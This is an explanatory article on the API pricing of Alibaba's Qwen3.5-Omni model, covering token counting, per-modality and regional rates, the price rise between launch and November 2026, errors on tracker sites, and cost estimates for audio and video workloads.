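# Qwen3.5-Omni: API pricing and availability on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio and Qwen Chat

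## What Alibaba released and how use of a model is billed

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced on Monday, 30 March 2026 (GMT8 Press, 2026). It takes in text, images, audio and video, and answers in text or speech. The industry calls each kind of input or output a modality, and calls a model that handles text, images, audio and video together omnimodal. Such a model appeals to customers mostly because it is convenient. Abdullahi explains in *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba's Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* (2026) that one model can handle a video call, a document, a voice note and a photo, so customers don't need four separate systems.

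Alibaba's Qwen Team, which builds Qwen3.5-Omni, compared it mainly with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the team reports that the largest version beats Gemini on key audio tasks and matches it on video with sound. Alibaba also compared the two on price, advertising input at under 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it said was less than a tenth of Gemini's price. To judge these price claims, a reader needs to know what a token is and how Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, bills for tokens.

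### Sizes and limits

Alibaba's statement listed three sizes, Plus, Flash and Light, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning*. Plus is the most capable and Light the least. A smaller model needs less computing for each answer, so it tends to be faster and cheaper. The Qwen Team reports that Flash starts to speak 235 milliseconds after a spoken question and Plus after 435, but it ran the two on different hardware setups and warned against a strict comparison. Alibaba Cloud's official price page, *Model inference pricing*, lists Flash at about a third of the price of Plus in Beijing and a little over a quarter in Singapore.

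The technical report and Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 1 April 2026, the catalogue of models that customers could call, cover Plus and Flash but not Light. The price page still had no entry for Light in late November 2026, so in practice anyone working out the cost of Qwen3.5-Omni chooses between those two sizes.

Alibaba also says the model has a context of 256K tokens, enough for over 10 hours of sound. For 720p video, it puts the limit at a little over 400 seconds, if the model sees one frame from each second. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, and the context is the maximum number it can handle in a single request, including the answer. In the April catalogue, the exact limit is 262,144 tokens, with up to 196,608 for the customer's input and up to 65,536 for the answer.

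The audio and video limits are roughly the context limit expressed in other units. *Qwen-Omni*, Alibaba Cloud's developer documentation of 31 March 2026, gives the conversion rates as 7 tokens for each second of sound and one token for each 32-by-32-pixel block of a picture. Ten hours of sound is therefore 252,000 tokens, which nearly fills the context. A single 720p picture (1,280 by 720 pixels) takes about 900 tokens, as many as two minutes of sound, which is why the video limit is in minutes and the audio limit in hours. At that rate, 400 frames would take 360,000 tokens, more than the context holds. However, Alibaba's sample code for an older omnimodal model samples two frames a second and counts them as one. The same pairing here would reduce the total to about 180,000 tokens, which fits.

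A customer cannot use the full 10 hours. At 7 tokens a second, a little under eight hours of audio reaches the 196,608-token input limit, and the later English edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* sets a lower limit of three hours of audio or one hour of video. An hour of video fits within the token limit only if the software sends smaller or fewer frames than in Alibaba's 720p example.

### Model Studio and Qwen Chat

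The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* listed the model as available at launch through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio and Qwen Chat. Alibaba did not publish the weights, the files needed to run the model on one's own machines.

Model Studio (Bailian in Chinese) is a platform for programmers and companies. They use the model through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. For example, a company that wants summaries of its recorded meetings writes a short program that names the model (`qwen3.5-omni-plus`), attaches a recording and a question, and requests either text alone or text with speech. The program also sends an API key, a code that identifies the account to charge. The answer arrives in pieces, and the last piece includes the number of tokens used.

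Qwen Chat, at chat.qwen.ai, is Alibaba's consumer chat service. People use it in a browser by typing or talking, without writing code. Only Model Studio customers pay per token.

CnTechPost reported that Alibaba Cloud planned to raise its AI computing prices by up to 34 percent from 18 April 2026, as demand for tokens exceeded the supply of computing power. Bailian had grown faster in the first quarter of that year than ever before.

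### From tokens to a bill

In text, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. Qwen3.5-Omni splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 250,000, and it converts pictures and sound into tokens of their own. After each request, Alibaba Cloud counts the tokens in each category, multiplies each count by that category's rate and adds the results. Sellers quote rates per million tokens because a single token costs so little.

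Alibaba Cloud's documentation gives a sample token count for a spoken reply to the question "Who are you?" The input is 207 tokens, all text, and the output is 103 tokens, of which 20 are text and 83 are audio. Alibaba Cloud does not explain why a three-word question takes 207 tokens; most likely, its service adds standing instructions before the question. A customer who estimates the bill from the visible words alone will underestimate it.

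Input is everything the customer's software sends, including the question, any files, and any earlier turns of the conversation that it resends. Output is everything the model produces. Sellers usually charge more for output because a model generates it one token at a time but can process many input tokens at once. For Plus, a token of text output costs nearly six times as much as a token of text input.

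Alibaba Cloud also prices Qwen3.5-Omni input by modality. It charges one rate for text, images and video frames and a much higher rate for audio, about seven and a half times as high for Plus in Beijing. If a video has a soundtrack, Alibaba Cloud charges for the picture and sound separately, each at its own rate.

A spoken answer costs about five times as much per token as a written one. One part of the model, the Thinker, writes the answer as text, and a second part, the Talker, turns that text into speech. The extra computing needed for speech may explain the higher price.

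When the realtime version of Qwen3.5-Omni speaks, Alibaba Cloud charges for the audio but not for the matching text. It applied the same rule to its older models. The April catalogue gives the example of a request to one of them, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, with 1,000 tokens each of text input, image input, text output and speech output. The text output is free, and the speech output makes up 96 percent of the total charge.

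An invented example shows how this billing affects a single advertised price. Suppose a seller charges 1 yuan per million tokens for text input, 8 for audio input, 6 for written output and 30 for speech, roughly the proportions Alibaba Cloud uses for Plus. Two customers each use 10 million tokens in a month, one for a text service and the other for a service that uses mostly audio input and speech output.

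| Category | Rate (yuan per million tokens) | Reading and writing: tokens | Cost (yuan) | Listening and talking: tokens | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text input | 1 | 8 million | 8 | 1 million | 1 |
| Audio input | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 million | 56 |
| Text output | 6 | 2 million | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech output | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 million | 60 |
| Total | | 10 million | 20 | 10 million | 117 |

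The customer with the talking service pays an average of 11.7 yuan per million tokens, almost six times the other customer's 2 yuan. The seller could truthfully advertise "1 yuan per million tokens", but that price applies only to the top line of the table.

Token prices are also hard to compare between models because the same recording can produce a different number of tokens in each. A second of sound counts as 7 tokens in Qwen3.5-Omni, 12.5 in the earlier Qwen3-Omni-Flash and 25 in the still older Qwen-Omni-Turbo. If all three had the same price per token, processing a recording with Qwen3.5-Omni would cost just over a quarter as much as with Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

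Alibaba released a successor to Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, on 18 September 2026, and Alibaba Cloud lists one input rate for all modalities. The new model answers only in text, so it needs only one output rate. The price of an hour of audio input fell by more than 98 percent with that release, according to *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

### Request size, region and list price

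Some models on Model Studio cost more per token when the request is long. Alibaba Cloud calls this tiered pricing. The number of input tokens in a request determines its tier, and that tier's rate applies to every token in the request, including those below the tier's threshold.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, which reads images and video, is one example. In Beijing, its input costs 1 yuan per million tokens for requests of up to 32,000 tokens, 1.5 yuan up to 128,000 and 3 yuan up to 256,000. The input for a 128,000-token request costs 0.192 yuan. At 129,000 tokens it costs 0.387 yuan, about twice as much, because the higher rate applies to all of the input. A price quoted as "from" or "under" some amount may therefore apply only to short requests.

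In late November 2026, the price page listed no tiers based on request length for Qwen3.5-Omni, so each rate applied to requests of any length within the model's limit. The page did list tiers for Qwen3.5-Plus, which takes text, images and video but does not produce speech. The names `qwen3.5-omni-plus` and `qwen3.5-plus` are easy to confuse, and the two models' prices differ widely.

Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.5-Omni in two regions, Beijing and Singapore, and the rate also depends on the region. Singapore costs roughly 50 to 55 percent more than Beijing for Plus and about 24 to 36 percent more for Flash. Each region needs its own API key. Alibaba Cloud keeps data and computing for the Beijing region in mainland China. For the Singapore region, it stores data in Singapore but may run the computing anywhere outside mainland China.

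Alibaba also offers a realtime version for live spoken conversation, under separate model names. In Beijing, its rates are 40 to 50 percent higher than the ordinary version's. Qwen3.5-Omni has 32 prices per million tokens, because each of its two sizes comes in an ordinary and a realtime version, and each version has four rates in each of two regions. The highest price, for speech output from realtime Plus in Singapore, is more than 200 times the lowest, for text input to ordinary Flash in Beijing.

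All 32 are list prices, the standard pay-as-you-go rates before any promotion. Promotions can lower these prices, and Alibaba Cloud refers customers to the Model Studio console for current offers. In late November, for example, it listed short requests to the text-and-image model Qwen3.7-Plus at 2 yuan per million input tokens, but a temporary 20 percent discount reduced the rate to 1.6 yuan. For some models, it also charges less for recently processed input kept in a cache. Customers may also pay charges beyond the token rates, such as fees when the model calls an outside tool.

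## What "under 0.8 yuan per million input tokens" covered, and how the price changed

The advertised 0.8 yuan per million input tokens matches the launch price of Plus in mainland China for text, images and video, but not audio. By late November, Alibaba Cloud listed the same three types of input at 7 yuan.

### The launch rates

DataLearner's *Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus*, an entry in a Chinese catalogue of AI models, lists four rates for Plus: 0.8 yuan for text, image or video input, 4.96 for audio input, 9.6 for text output and 61.322 for speech output. These and all later rates are per million tokens. The Chinese technology site Zhidx reported the same rates at launch and added that they applied to requests of up to 128,000 tokens.

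DataLearner lists the prices without a currency, and the English edition of Zhidx gives them in dollars, but they only make sense in yuan. If they were in dollars, text input in China would have cost twice the $0.40 that customers abroad saw, and speech output would have cost more than it did in Singapore even after the later price rise.

Audio input cost 6.2 times the advertised price, even though sound is the main reason to choose this model over the similarly named Qwen3.5-Plus. In Beijing, Qwen3.5-Plus input also costs 0.8 yuan per million tokens for requests of up to 128,000 tokens, and its output costs 4.8 yuan per million, half the launch rate of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. A customer with no sound to process could therefore get the advertised input price with Qwen3.5-Plus and pay less for output.

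The rate for Plus was exactly 0.8 yuan, so the word "under" most likely allowed for the smaller sizes. *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Plus at $0.40 for input and $4.80 for output. The company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.5 Omni Flash* lists Flash at $0.10 and $0.80. If Flash input also cost a quarter as much as Plus input in Beijing, its price was 0.2 yuan.

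The prices of the two models that don't handle sound support that guess. In its April catalogue, Alibaba Cloud listed Singapore input at $0.40 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus and $0.10 for the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, the same as for the two omnimodal sizes. Output from each omnimodal size cost twice as much as output from its counterpart, so Alibaba seems to have copied the input prices and doubled the output prices. In Beijing, short requests to Qwen3.5-Flash cost 0.2 yuan per million tokens for input and 2 yuan for output, so the same rule would give 0.2 and 4 yuan for the omnimodal Flash.

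The rule also suggests that the input price rose for requests above 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-Plus charges 2 yuan per million input tokens for those requests instead of 0.8, and the higher rate applies to all of the request's input. If the omnimodal Plus model followed the same tiers, the input for a 150,000-token request cost 0.30 yuan instead of 0.12. Long documents and videos could exceed 128,000 tokens, but audio recordings alone could not, because the three-hour audio limit comes to only about 76,000 tokens.

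### Dollar prices and the free preview

The advertised price applied only in mainland China. Abroad, text input to Plus cost $0.40 per million tokens, or 2.8 yuan at about 7 yuan to the dollar, which is roughly three and a half times the mainland price. Text output had the same markup, costing $4.80 abroad and 9.6 yuan in mainland China. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* lists the same two dollar prices in data from 3 April, but they come from Artificial Analysis, so the article does not add independent evidence.

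No one may have paid these rates at first. On 1 April, two days after the launch, Alibaba Cloud described Plus and Flash as in preview and calls to them as "temporarily free" in both Beijing and Singapore. Customers paid only for any outside tools the model called. The announced rates were probably what Alibaba meant to charge after the preview, for which the catalogue gave no end date.

### The official list in November 2026

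Alibaba Cloud listed the following prices on 27 November 2026, in yuan per million tokens.

| Region | Model | Text, image and video input | Audio input | Text output | Speech output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Plus | 7 | 53 | 40 | 213 |
| Beijing | Flash | 2.2 | 18 | 13.3 | 72 |
| Beijing | Plus, realtime | 10 | 80 | 60 | 300 |
| Beijing | Flash, realtime | 3.3 | 27 | 20 | 107 |
| Singapore | Plus | 10.49 | 82.44 | 62.20 | 329.74 |
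| Singapore | Flash | 3 | 22.48 | 16.49 | 89.18 |
| Singapore | Plus, realtime | 15.74 | 123.65 | 92.93 | 464.64 |
| Singapore | Flash, realtime | 4.12 | 33.72 | 24.73 | 132.65 |

None of the 32 prices is below 0.8 yuan. The lowest, text input to Flash in Beijing, is 2.75 times that figure.

The Singapore prices look odd because they are dollar prices converted to yuan. Dividing each by about 7.49 gives a round number. In dollars, Plus costs $1.40 for text input, $11 for audio input, $8.30 for text output and $44 for speech output. Flash costs $0.40, $3, $2.20 and $11.90, in the same order. These can be compared directly with the dollar prices from the launch.

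| Rate | At launch | November 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, Beijing: text, image and video input | 0.8 yuan | 7 yuan | 8.8 |
| Plus, Beijing: audio input | 4.96 yuan | 53 yuan | 10.7 |
| Plus, Beijing: text output | 9.6 yuan | 40 yuan | 4.2 |
| Plus, Beijing: speech output | 61.322 yuan | 213 yuan | 3.5 |
| Plus, Singapore: text input | $0.40 | $1.40 | 3.5 |
| Plus, Singapore: text output | $4.80 | $8.30 | 1.7 |
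| Flash, Singapore: text input | $0.10 | $0.40 | 4.0 |
| Flash, Singapore: text output | $0.80 | $2.20 | 2.8 |

Prices rose much more in Beijing than in Singapore, which narrowed the gap. Singapore's price for text input to Plus went from about three and a half times Beijing's to one and a half times.

In Beijing, input prices rose more than output prices, so the increase in a customer's bill depends on their mix of input and output. At Plus's actual rates, the text service in the earlier invented example would have cost 25.6 yuan at launch and 136 yuan in November, 5.3 times as much. The talking service would have gone from about 158 yuan to 804, or 5.1 times as much. The increase is largest when a customer sends a lot of audio and gets back a little text, as in transcribing or summarising calls. For 9 million tokens of audio input and 1 million of text output, the bill goes from about 54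 yuan to 517, nearly ten times as much.

These multiples apply to requests of up to 128,000 tokens. The November list has no tiers for Qwen3.5-Omni, so if longer requests to Plus did cost 2 yuan at launch, their input price rose only 3.5 times.

The price rose for the same model. In April, the name `qwen3.5-omni-plus` pointed to a fixed version dated 15 March 2026. Alibaba Cloud still sold that version in November, but at the higher prices of 7, 53, 40 and 213 yuan.

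### When and why the price rose

Alibaba Cloud's price page gives neither a date nor a reason for the rise, but other price lists narrow down the date. One price tracker already showed a higher price for Flash in early June. On 4 July CloudPrice, a site that compares AI model prices, listed Flash at $0.40 for text input, the same as in November. On 26 July Qwen's product page for the realtime version of Flash showed 3.3, 27, 20 and 107 yuan, the same prices as in the November list.

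For Plus, the earliest sign is a little later, on 27 July, when CloudPrice listed the realtime version at $2.10 for text input, which matches the November price in Singapore. On 1 August, *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus API*, a page from the reseller EmpirioLabs, listed input at $1.40 for text and $11 for audio, which are also the November rates.

It is harder to say when the launch rates ended. DataLearner still listed 0.8 yuan for Plus on 1 May, and LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-Omni Flash on Alibaba Cloud PAI-EAS* listed $0.10 for Flash on 4 May. But Artificial Analysis still showed launch prices in September, well after the rise, so an old price on a tracker is weak evidence that Alibaba was still offering it. It is safest to conclude that the price of Flash rose between the start of April and early June, and the price of Plus by late July.

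Alibaba Cloud's increase in AI computing prices, planned for 18 April, was too small to explain a rise from 0.8 yuan to 7, although the timing is plausible. The increase was at most 34 percent, which would have raised 0.8 yuan to about 1.07. In connection with the increase, CnTechPost mentioned demand for tokens, rising supply-chain costs and a 100 percent increase in some prices at the rival Zhipu AI in February.

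Alibaba Cloud did not change the prices of comparable models. Between April and November, the Beijing price of short requests to Qwen3.5-Plus stayed at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 4.8 yuan per million output tokens. The prices of Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the previous omnimodal model, also stayed the same. A shortage of computing power may still have contributed to the increase, since the omnimodal models need extra computing for speech, but it did not raise the prices of all models.

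A better explanation may be that the launch price was introductory. At launch, audio input to Plus cost 4.96 yuan, less than a third of the 15.8 yuan Alibaba Cloud charged for Qwen3-Omni-Flash, even though Plus was the newer and more capable model. The November prices for the new Flash are much closer to its predecessor's.

| Beijing rate (yuan per million tokens) | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash, November |
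|---|---|---|
| Text input | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Image and video input | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Audio input | 15.8 | 18 |
| Text output, after image, video or audio input | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Speech output | 62.6 | 72 |

Most of these rates are 5 to 22 percent higher than the older model's, and the rate for images and video is a third lower. An ordinary new generation might be priced this way, which would make the March prices the unusual ones. Alibaba has not confirmed this. It is also possible that nobody ever paid the advertised price, because the free preview may have lasted until the higher rates took effect. Customers would then have gone straight from paying nothing to paying 7 yuan.

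### The price cut with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash

A rate of 0.8 yuan returned in September with the successor model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The new model has a context of 1 million tokens, about four times that of Qwen3.5-Omni, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). 송 (2026) wrote in *가격은 5분의 1인데 오디오는 더 잘 알아듣는다…중국 AI 기업의 도전장* that it plans tasks and runs tools by itself, and that its input costs a fifth as much as that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

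In Beijing, Alibaba Cloud charges 0.8 yuan for all types of input to the new model, including audio, and 2.7 yuan for output. Cached input costs 0.1 yuan. The same prices apply in Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. Prices are higher in Singapore, at 1.094 yuan for input and 3.427 yuan for output. The 0.8 yuan rate therefore covers audio and is available outside mainland China, neither of which was true of the price Alibaba advertised in March.

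凤凰网 reported price cuts of more than 98 percent for an hour of audio input and more than 93 percent for an hour of video with sound. The size of the cut depends on which old price is used for comparison.

| Earlier audio rate (Beijing) | Yuan per million tokens | Cut to 0.8 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Plus, raised price | 53 | 98.5 percent |
| Flash, raised price | 18 | 95.6 percent |
| Plus, launch price | 4.96 | 83.9 percent |

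The saving exceeds 98 percent only when measured against the raised price of Plus, assuming that both models turn an hour of sound into about the same number of tokens. The claim would still hold if the new model used up to about 30 percent more tokens. Plus is also the older model in the performance comparison that 凤凰网 reported, in which the new model's average score over 30 tests was more than 26 percent higher. Alibaba seems to have compared its new Flash with its old Plus on both price and performance. That is reasonable if the smaller new model performs better, but customers of the old Flash saved less than the headline figure.

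The claim about video also fits the raised price of Plus. Suppose an hour of video fills the older model's input limit of 196,608 tokens, and about 25,000 of them are audio. At 7 yuan per million tokens for images and 53 for audio, moving to a flat 0.8 yuan cuts the cost by 93.8 percent. Compared with the launch price, the price of images and text did not fall, because it was already 0.8 yuan in March.

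Output from Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash costs customers more than its price per token suggests, because by default the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning is billed as output. Qwen3.5-Omni does not write out its reasoning first. In a sample request from Alibaba Cloud, with 114 tokens of audio and 57 of text as input, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash used 416 tokens to reason and 53 to summarise the short recording, so almost nine-tenths of the output was reasoning.

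At the new model's rates, that request costs about 0.0014 yuan. With the same input and answer length, Plus would cost about 0.0086 yuan at the November prices and 0.0011 yuan at the launch prices. The new model is therefore about 84 percent cheaper than Plus at the raised price and about 25 percent more expensive than Plus at the launch price. The comparison would favour the new model more for long recordings, because input would then make up most of the bill.

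Customers who want a spoken answer to an ordinary request still need Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba Cloud's documentation recommends it for speech, and the newer model for summaries, subtitles and questions about recordings. The increase in speech prices therefore still affects, for example, anyone building a service that reads its answers aloud.

A cheaper choice for live conversation is the realtime version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which does produce speech. Alibaba Cloud lists its speech output at 12 yuan in Beijing, compared with 107 for the older realtime Flash and 300 for realtime Plus. Text, image and video input is 1.5 yuan, audio input is 6 and text output is 4.5. Alibaba Cloud also charges for the text that accompanies the speech, which it doesn't do for realtime Qwen3.5-Omni, but this adds little to the bill.

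### Errors in price trackers

Many developers look up prices on comparison sites, but several of these sites had wrong prices for this model, some because they hadn't updated them. On 10 September, Artificial Analysis still listed Plus at $0.40 and $4.80, although EmpirioLabs had listed text input at $1.40 for more than a month.

On 8 September, Artificial Analysis wrongly called Flash's input price very competitive because it used the old price of $0.10. The list price in Singapore was by then $0.40, well above the median of $0.23 for similar models. Flash's output price of $2.20 was about three times the median of $0.70. Plus's prices, $1.40 for input and $8.30 for output, are still below the medians of $1.88 and $9.50 for its class.

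Those medians use one input price and one output price per model, so they don't show the difference between Qwen3.5-Omni's text and audio prices. Audio input to Plus costs $11 in Singapore, almost eight times as much as text input.

CloudPrice had the newer prices but seems to have listed audio input prices as output prices. On 4 July it listed Flash at $0.40 for input and $3 for output. In Singapore, $3 is the price of audio input, while text output costs $2.20 and speech output $11.90. It listed the realtime version of Plus at $2.10 for input and $16.50 for output, but $16.50 is the audio input price. Output costs $12.40 for text and $62 for speech.

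Two matches like that are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the tracker's software probably read two input prices and recorded the second as the output price. CloudPrice also labeled realtime Plus as text-only and listed a half-price batch rate for it, which makes little sense for live conversation. Someone planning a voice service from that page would have expected to pay $16.50 for speech, about a quarter of the real price.

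## What an hour of audio or a short video costs

Qwen3.5-Omni's target customers included short-video and live-streaming companies. DataLearner lists understanding and moderating content for such platforms among the model's uses, and Alibaba Cloud's launch documentation also mentions content moderation. These companies measure video in minutes, so they need to know how many tokens a minute contains.

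According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the model can automatically divide a video into scenes and can describe it in the style of a screenplay, with timestamps, details of the characters and how the sound relates to them. A short-video company could use this to cut long recordings into clips or make its library searchable, and a live-streaming company could check broadcasts for banned content. Wallstreetcn's *Qwen3.5-Omni In-Depth Experience* (2026) suggested smaller jobs, such as summarising a two-hour meeting or working out why a sales video went viral.

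There is no public record of a short-video or live-streaming company adopting the model, or of what one paid, so the costs below are calculated from Alibaba Cloud's rules for counting tokens. Unless stated otherwise, they use the Beijing prices for Plus. At launch, a million tokens cost 0.8 yuan for text and picture input, 4.96 yuan for audio input and 9.6 yuan for text output. In November, those prices were 7, 53 and 40 yuan.

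### How sound and video become tokens

Audio uses 7 tokens a second, so an hour comes to 25,200 tokens. An hour of silence costs as much as an hour of conversation because only the length matters.

Most of those 7 tokens come from the part of the model that processes sound, which produces one token every 160 milliseconds, or 6.25 per second. The Qwen Team also inserts written timestamps at random intervals so that the model can keep track of time, and these probably account for the rest.

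The model's speech output uses 12.5 tokens per second. An hour of it would cost about 9.60 yuan at the November rate, seven times as much as an hour of audio input.

Video takes more steps. Alibaba Cloud publishes a short program for estimating the number of tokens in a video file, which works roughly like this:

1. Take two frames from each second of video.
2. Shrink each frame, if necessary, until it contains no more than 640 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels.
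3. Count one token per block, but count each pair of frames only once.

A 720p frame shrinks to 1,056 by 576 pixels, which is 33 blocks by 18, or 594 tokens. One second of 720p video uses 594 tokens for the picture and 7 for the sound. Sound has a much higher price per token, but a second of picture costs about 11 times as much as a second of sound at the November rates.

These rules also explain the advertised limit of "more than 400 seconds" of 720p video. At the maximum of 640 tokens per second for the picture, plus 7 for sound, a context of 262,144 tokens holds 405 seconds.

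The program also limits each file to 2,048 frames and 180,224 picture tokens. It starts to shrink 720p frames further once a video reaches a little under five minutes. In an hour-long file, it takes one frame about every 1.8 seconds and reduces it to 544 by 288 pixels. The hour comes to about 157,000 picture tokens, which cost 1.10 yuan in November. The sound costs more, at 1.34 yuan.

If a customer cuts the same hour into 60 one-minute files, each file gets the full two frames per second at the larger size. The picture tokens rise to 2.1 million and cost about 15 yuan, almost 14 times as much as for the uncut video. Alibaba Cloud recommends splitting long videos when the customer needs a detailed description.

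### Summarising an hour of speech

Summarizing an hour-long recording, with a 200-token instruction and a 1,000-token summary (about 750 English words), would have cost 0.135 yuan at launch and 1.38 yuan in November. The audio accounted for 93 percent of the cost at launch and 97 percent in November, so asking for a shorter summary saves very little.

A full transcript adds more to the cost. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens. That output costs 0.48 yuan at the November rate, which brings the total to 1.82 yuan.

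Having the model read the summary aloud would cost even more than the transcript. Reading 750 words takes about five minutes, or 3,750 tokens of speech, which cost 0.80 yuan in November.

The increase in cost matters mainly at high volume. Summarising the two-hour meeting in Wallstreetcn's example would have cost 0.26 yuan at launch and 2.71 yuan in November. For a call centre that processes 10,000 hours of recordings daily, the bill would rise from about 1,350 yuan to 13,800 yuan a day.

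Because the bill depends on length, such a customer could save money by removing silences before uploading the recordings. Switching from Plus to Flash would save more, reducing the November cost of an hour from 1.38 yuan to 0.47. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, the successor model, would process the same hour for about 0.02 yuan with its written reasoning switched off.

### Describing a one-minute clip

The next example is a 60-second 720p clip, with a description of about 1,000 tokens. A vertical phone video of the same size has the same number of tokens.

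| Item | Tokens | Cost at launch (yuan) | Cost in November (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 35,642 | 0.0285 | 0.2495 |
| Sound | 420 | 0.0021 | 0.0223 |
| Written description | 1,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0400 |
| Total | 37,062 | 0.0402 | 0.3118 |

The picture accounts for 71 percent of the bill at launch and 80 percent in November. Removing the sound would save only about 7 percent in November.

Processing a million clips a day with Plus would have cost about 40,000 yuan a day at launch and 312,000 in November, or about 15 million and 114 million yuan a year. Flash would have cost about 99,000 yuan a day in November. The successor would cost about 32,000 yuan a day with reasoning switched off, which is less than Plus at its launch price.

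The table excludes the customer's instructions, which can be long. The customer pays for them with every request. One prompt that Alibaba Cloud recommends for detailed descriptions with the successor model is well over a thousand words long. With Plus, a 2,000-token prompt would add 14,000 yuan a day at the November rate. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts several videos in one request, so five of these clips could share a prompt and still fit within the input limit.

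#### Resolution and frame rate

By default, a 1080p clip costs the same as a 720p one, because the program shrinks both to the same size. Customers can also set the maximum number of pixels per frame. For quick, cheap checks with Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba Cloud recommends 230,400 pixels (640 by 360). For tagging short videos, it recommends between 921,600 (a full 720p frame) and 2,073,600 (a full 1080p frame).

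The table below shows the cost of the same one-minute clip at each size, assuming the customer's setting replaces the default maximum in the estimate.

| Maximum frame size | Picture tokens per second | Cost at launch (yuan) | Cost in November (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230,400 pixels | 220 | 0.022 | 0.155 |
| Default | 594 | 0.040 | 0.312 |
| 921,600 pixels, 720p clip | 880 | 0.054 | 0.432 |
| 2,073,600 pixels, 1080p clip | 1,980 | 0.107 | 0.894 |

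The highest setting costs almost six times as much as the lowest in November. It may be worth paying for if the model has to read small text on screen, but a company that only wants to sort clips by subject could probably use the lowest.

Halving the frame rate to one frame per second would halve the picture tokens and reduce the November cost at the default size from 0.312 yuan to 0.187. Alibaba Cloud suggests a higher frame rate for fast action and reports stable results from the successor at up to 15 frames per second.

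The published program assumes two frames per second, so costs at higher frame rates are less certain. If each pair of frames still counts once, four frames per second would double the picture cost. At 15 frames per second, the limit of 180,224 picture tokens per file would apply, so the picture in a one-minute clip would cost at most 1.26 yuan with Plus in November, about five times the default cost.

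#### The saving with the newer model

Switching to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash cuts the input cost of a one-minute clip by 89 percent from the November price of Plus. The saving is larger for an hour of video with sound, for which 凤凰网 reported a price cut of more than 93 percent. Alibaba Cloud counts audio and video tokens the same way for both models.

This is because the price of audio fell more than the price of images, and audio makes up a much smaller share of the bill for a short clip than for an hour-long file.

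### Monitoring an hour of live video

The realtime version seems the obvious choice for live streams. Alibaba Cloud's documentation for it, *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, describes a model that takes in continuous sound and frames from a video stream. A connection lasts at most 120 minutes, so monitoring a longer broadcast requires reconnecting.

But the realtime version is for conversation, and moderation doesn't usually need an instant spoken reply. The ordinary version can also work on a live broadcast if the customer's software cuts it into short pieces. Alibaba Cloud explains that "non-realtime" refers to how software sends requests and doesn't mean that processing is delayed. It describes a similar setup that uses the successor model for customer-service calls, where software cuts the audio whenever the speaker stops and sends each piece to the model.

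Suppose a company sends one-minute pieces of video to the ordinary version at the cheap setting of 230,400 pixels. Each piece comes with a 100-token instruction and gets a 40-token verdict. For the realtime version, suppose it sends one 640-by-360 frame per second and asks for the same written verdicts.

| Item, for one hour | Ordinary Plus, launch (yuan) | Ordinary Plus, November (yuan) | Realtime Plus, November (yuan) |
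|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.634 | 5.54 | 7.99 |
| Sound | 0.125 | 1.34 | 2.02 |
| Instructions and verdicts | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.787 | 7.02 | 10.21 |

The realtime column is the least certain. Its figures are based on counting each frame as a separate still image and charging for each part of the stream only once. If the realtime version counts each pair of frames once, the picture cost would be halved. If earlier parts of the stream are charged again as the session goes on, the bill could be much higher. There is no launch column for the realtime version because the launch rates DataLearner lists are for the ordinary version.

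A platform with 1,000 simultaneous broadcasts running around the clock would pay about 19,000 yuan a day for the ordinary version at the launch rates and 168,000 yuan at the November rates. Using the default frame size would raise the November cost of an hour of broadcast from 7 yuan to more than 16.

The rate limit could also be a problem. Qwen lists a limit of 100,000 tokens per minute for the realtime version of Flash, which is enough for seven of these streams, or one if the company sends full 720p frames. A large platform would need a much higher limit to monitor all its broadcasts this way.

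The successor's ordinary version would do the same monitoring for about 0.67 yuan an hour with reasoning switched off, slightly less than Plus cost at launch. A company that stayed with Plus could save money by sending fewer frames. With one 640-by-360 frame every five seconds, plus all the sound, the November cost falls from 7.02 yuan to about 2.60, and sound becomes the largest item. But the model could miss anything on screen for less than five seconds. The company could reduce that risk by using this lower rate for most streams and sending more frames when the model finds something suspicious.

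## Whether it cost less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro

The claim was true for the input Alibaba advertised. In mainland China at launch, a million tokens of text, images or video cost 0.8 yuan with Plus and about 14 yuan with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Plus cost about 6 percent as much. Outside China, Plus cost 20 percent as much as Gemini for text input. By November 2026, Plus cost mainland customers half as much as Gemini.

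Alibaba's argument was short. Its model costs under 0.8 yuan, Gemini costs more than ten times that, and so a customer who chooses Alibaba saves more than nine-tenths. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The two prices buy the same thing, such as the same document or the same hour of speech.
2. One customer, in one market, could pay either price.
3. Both prices apply to requests of the same size.
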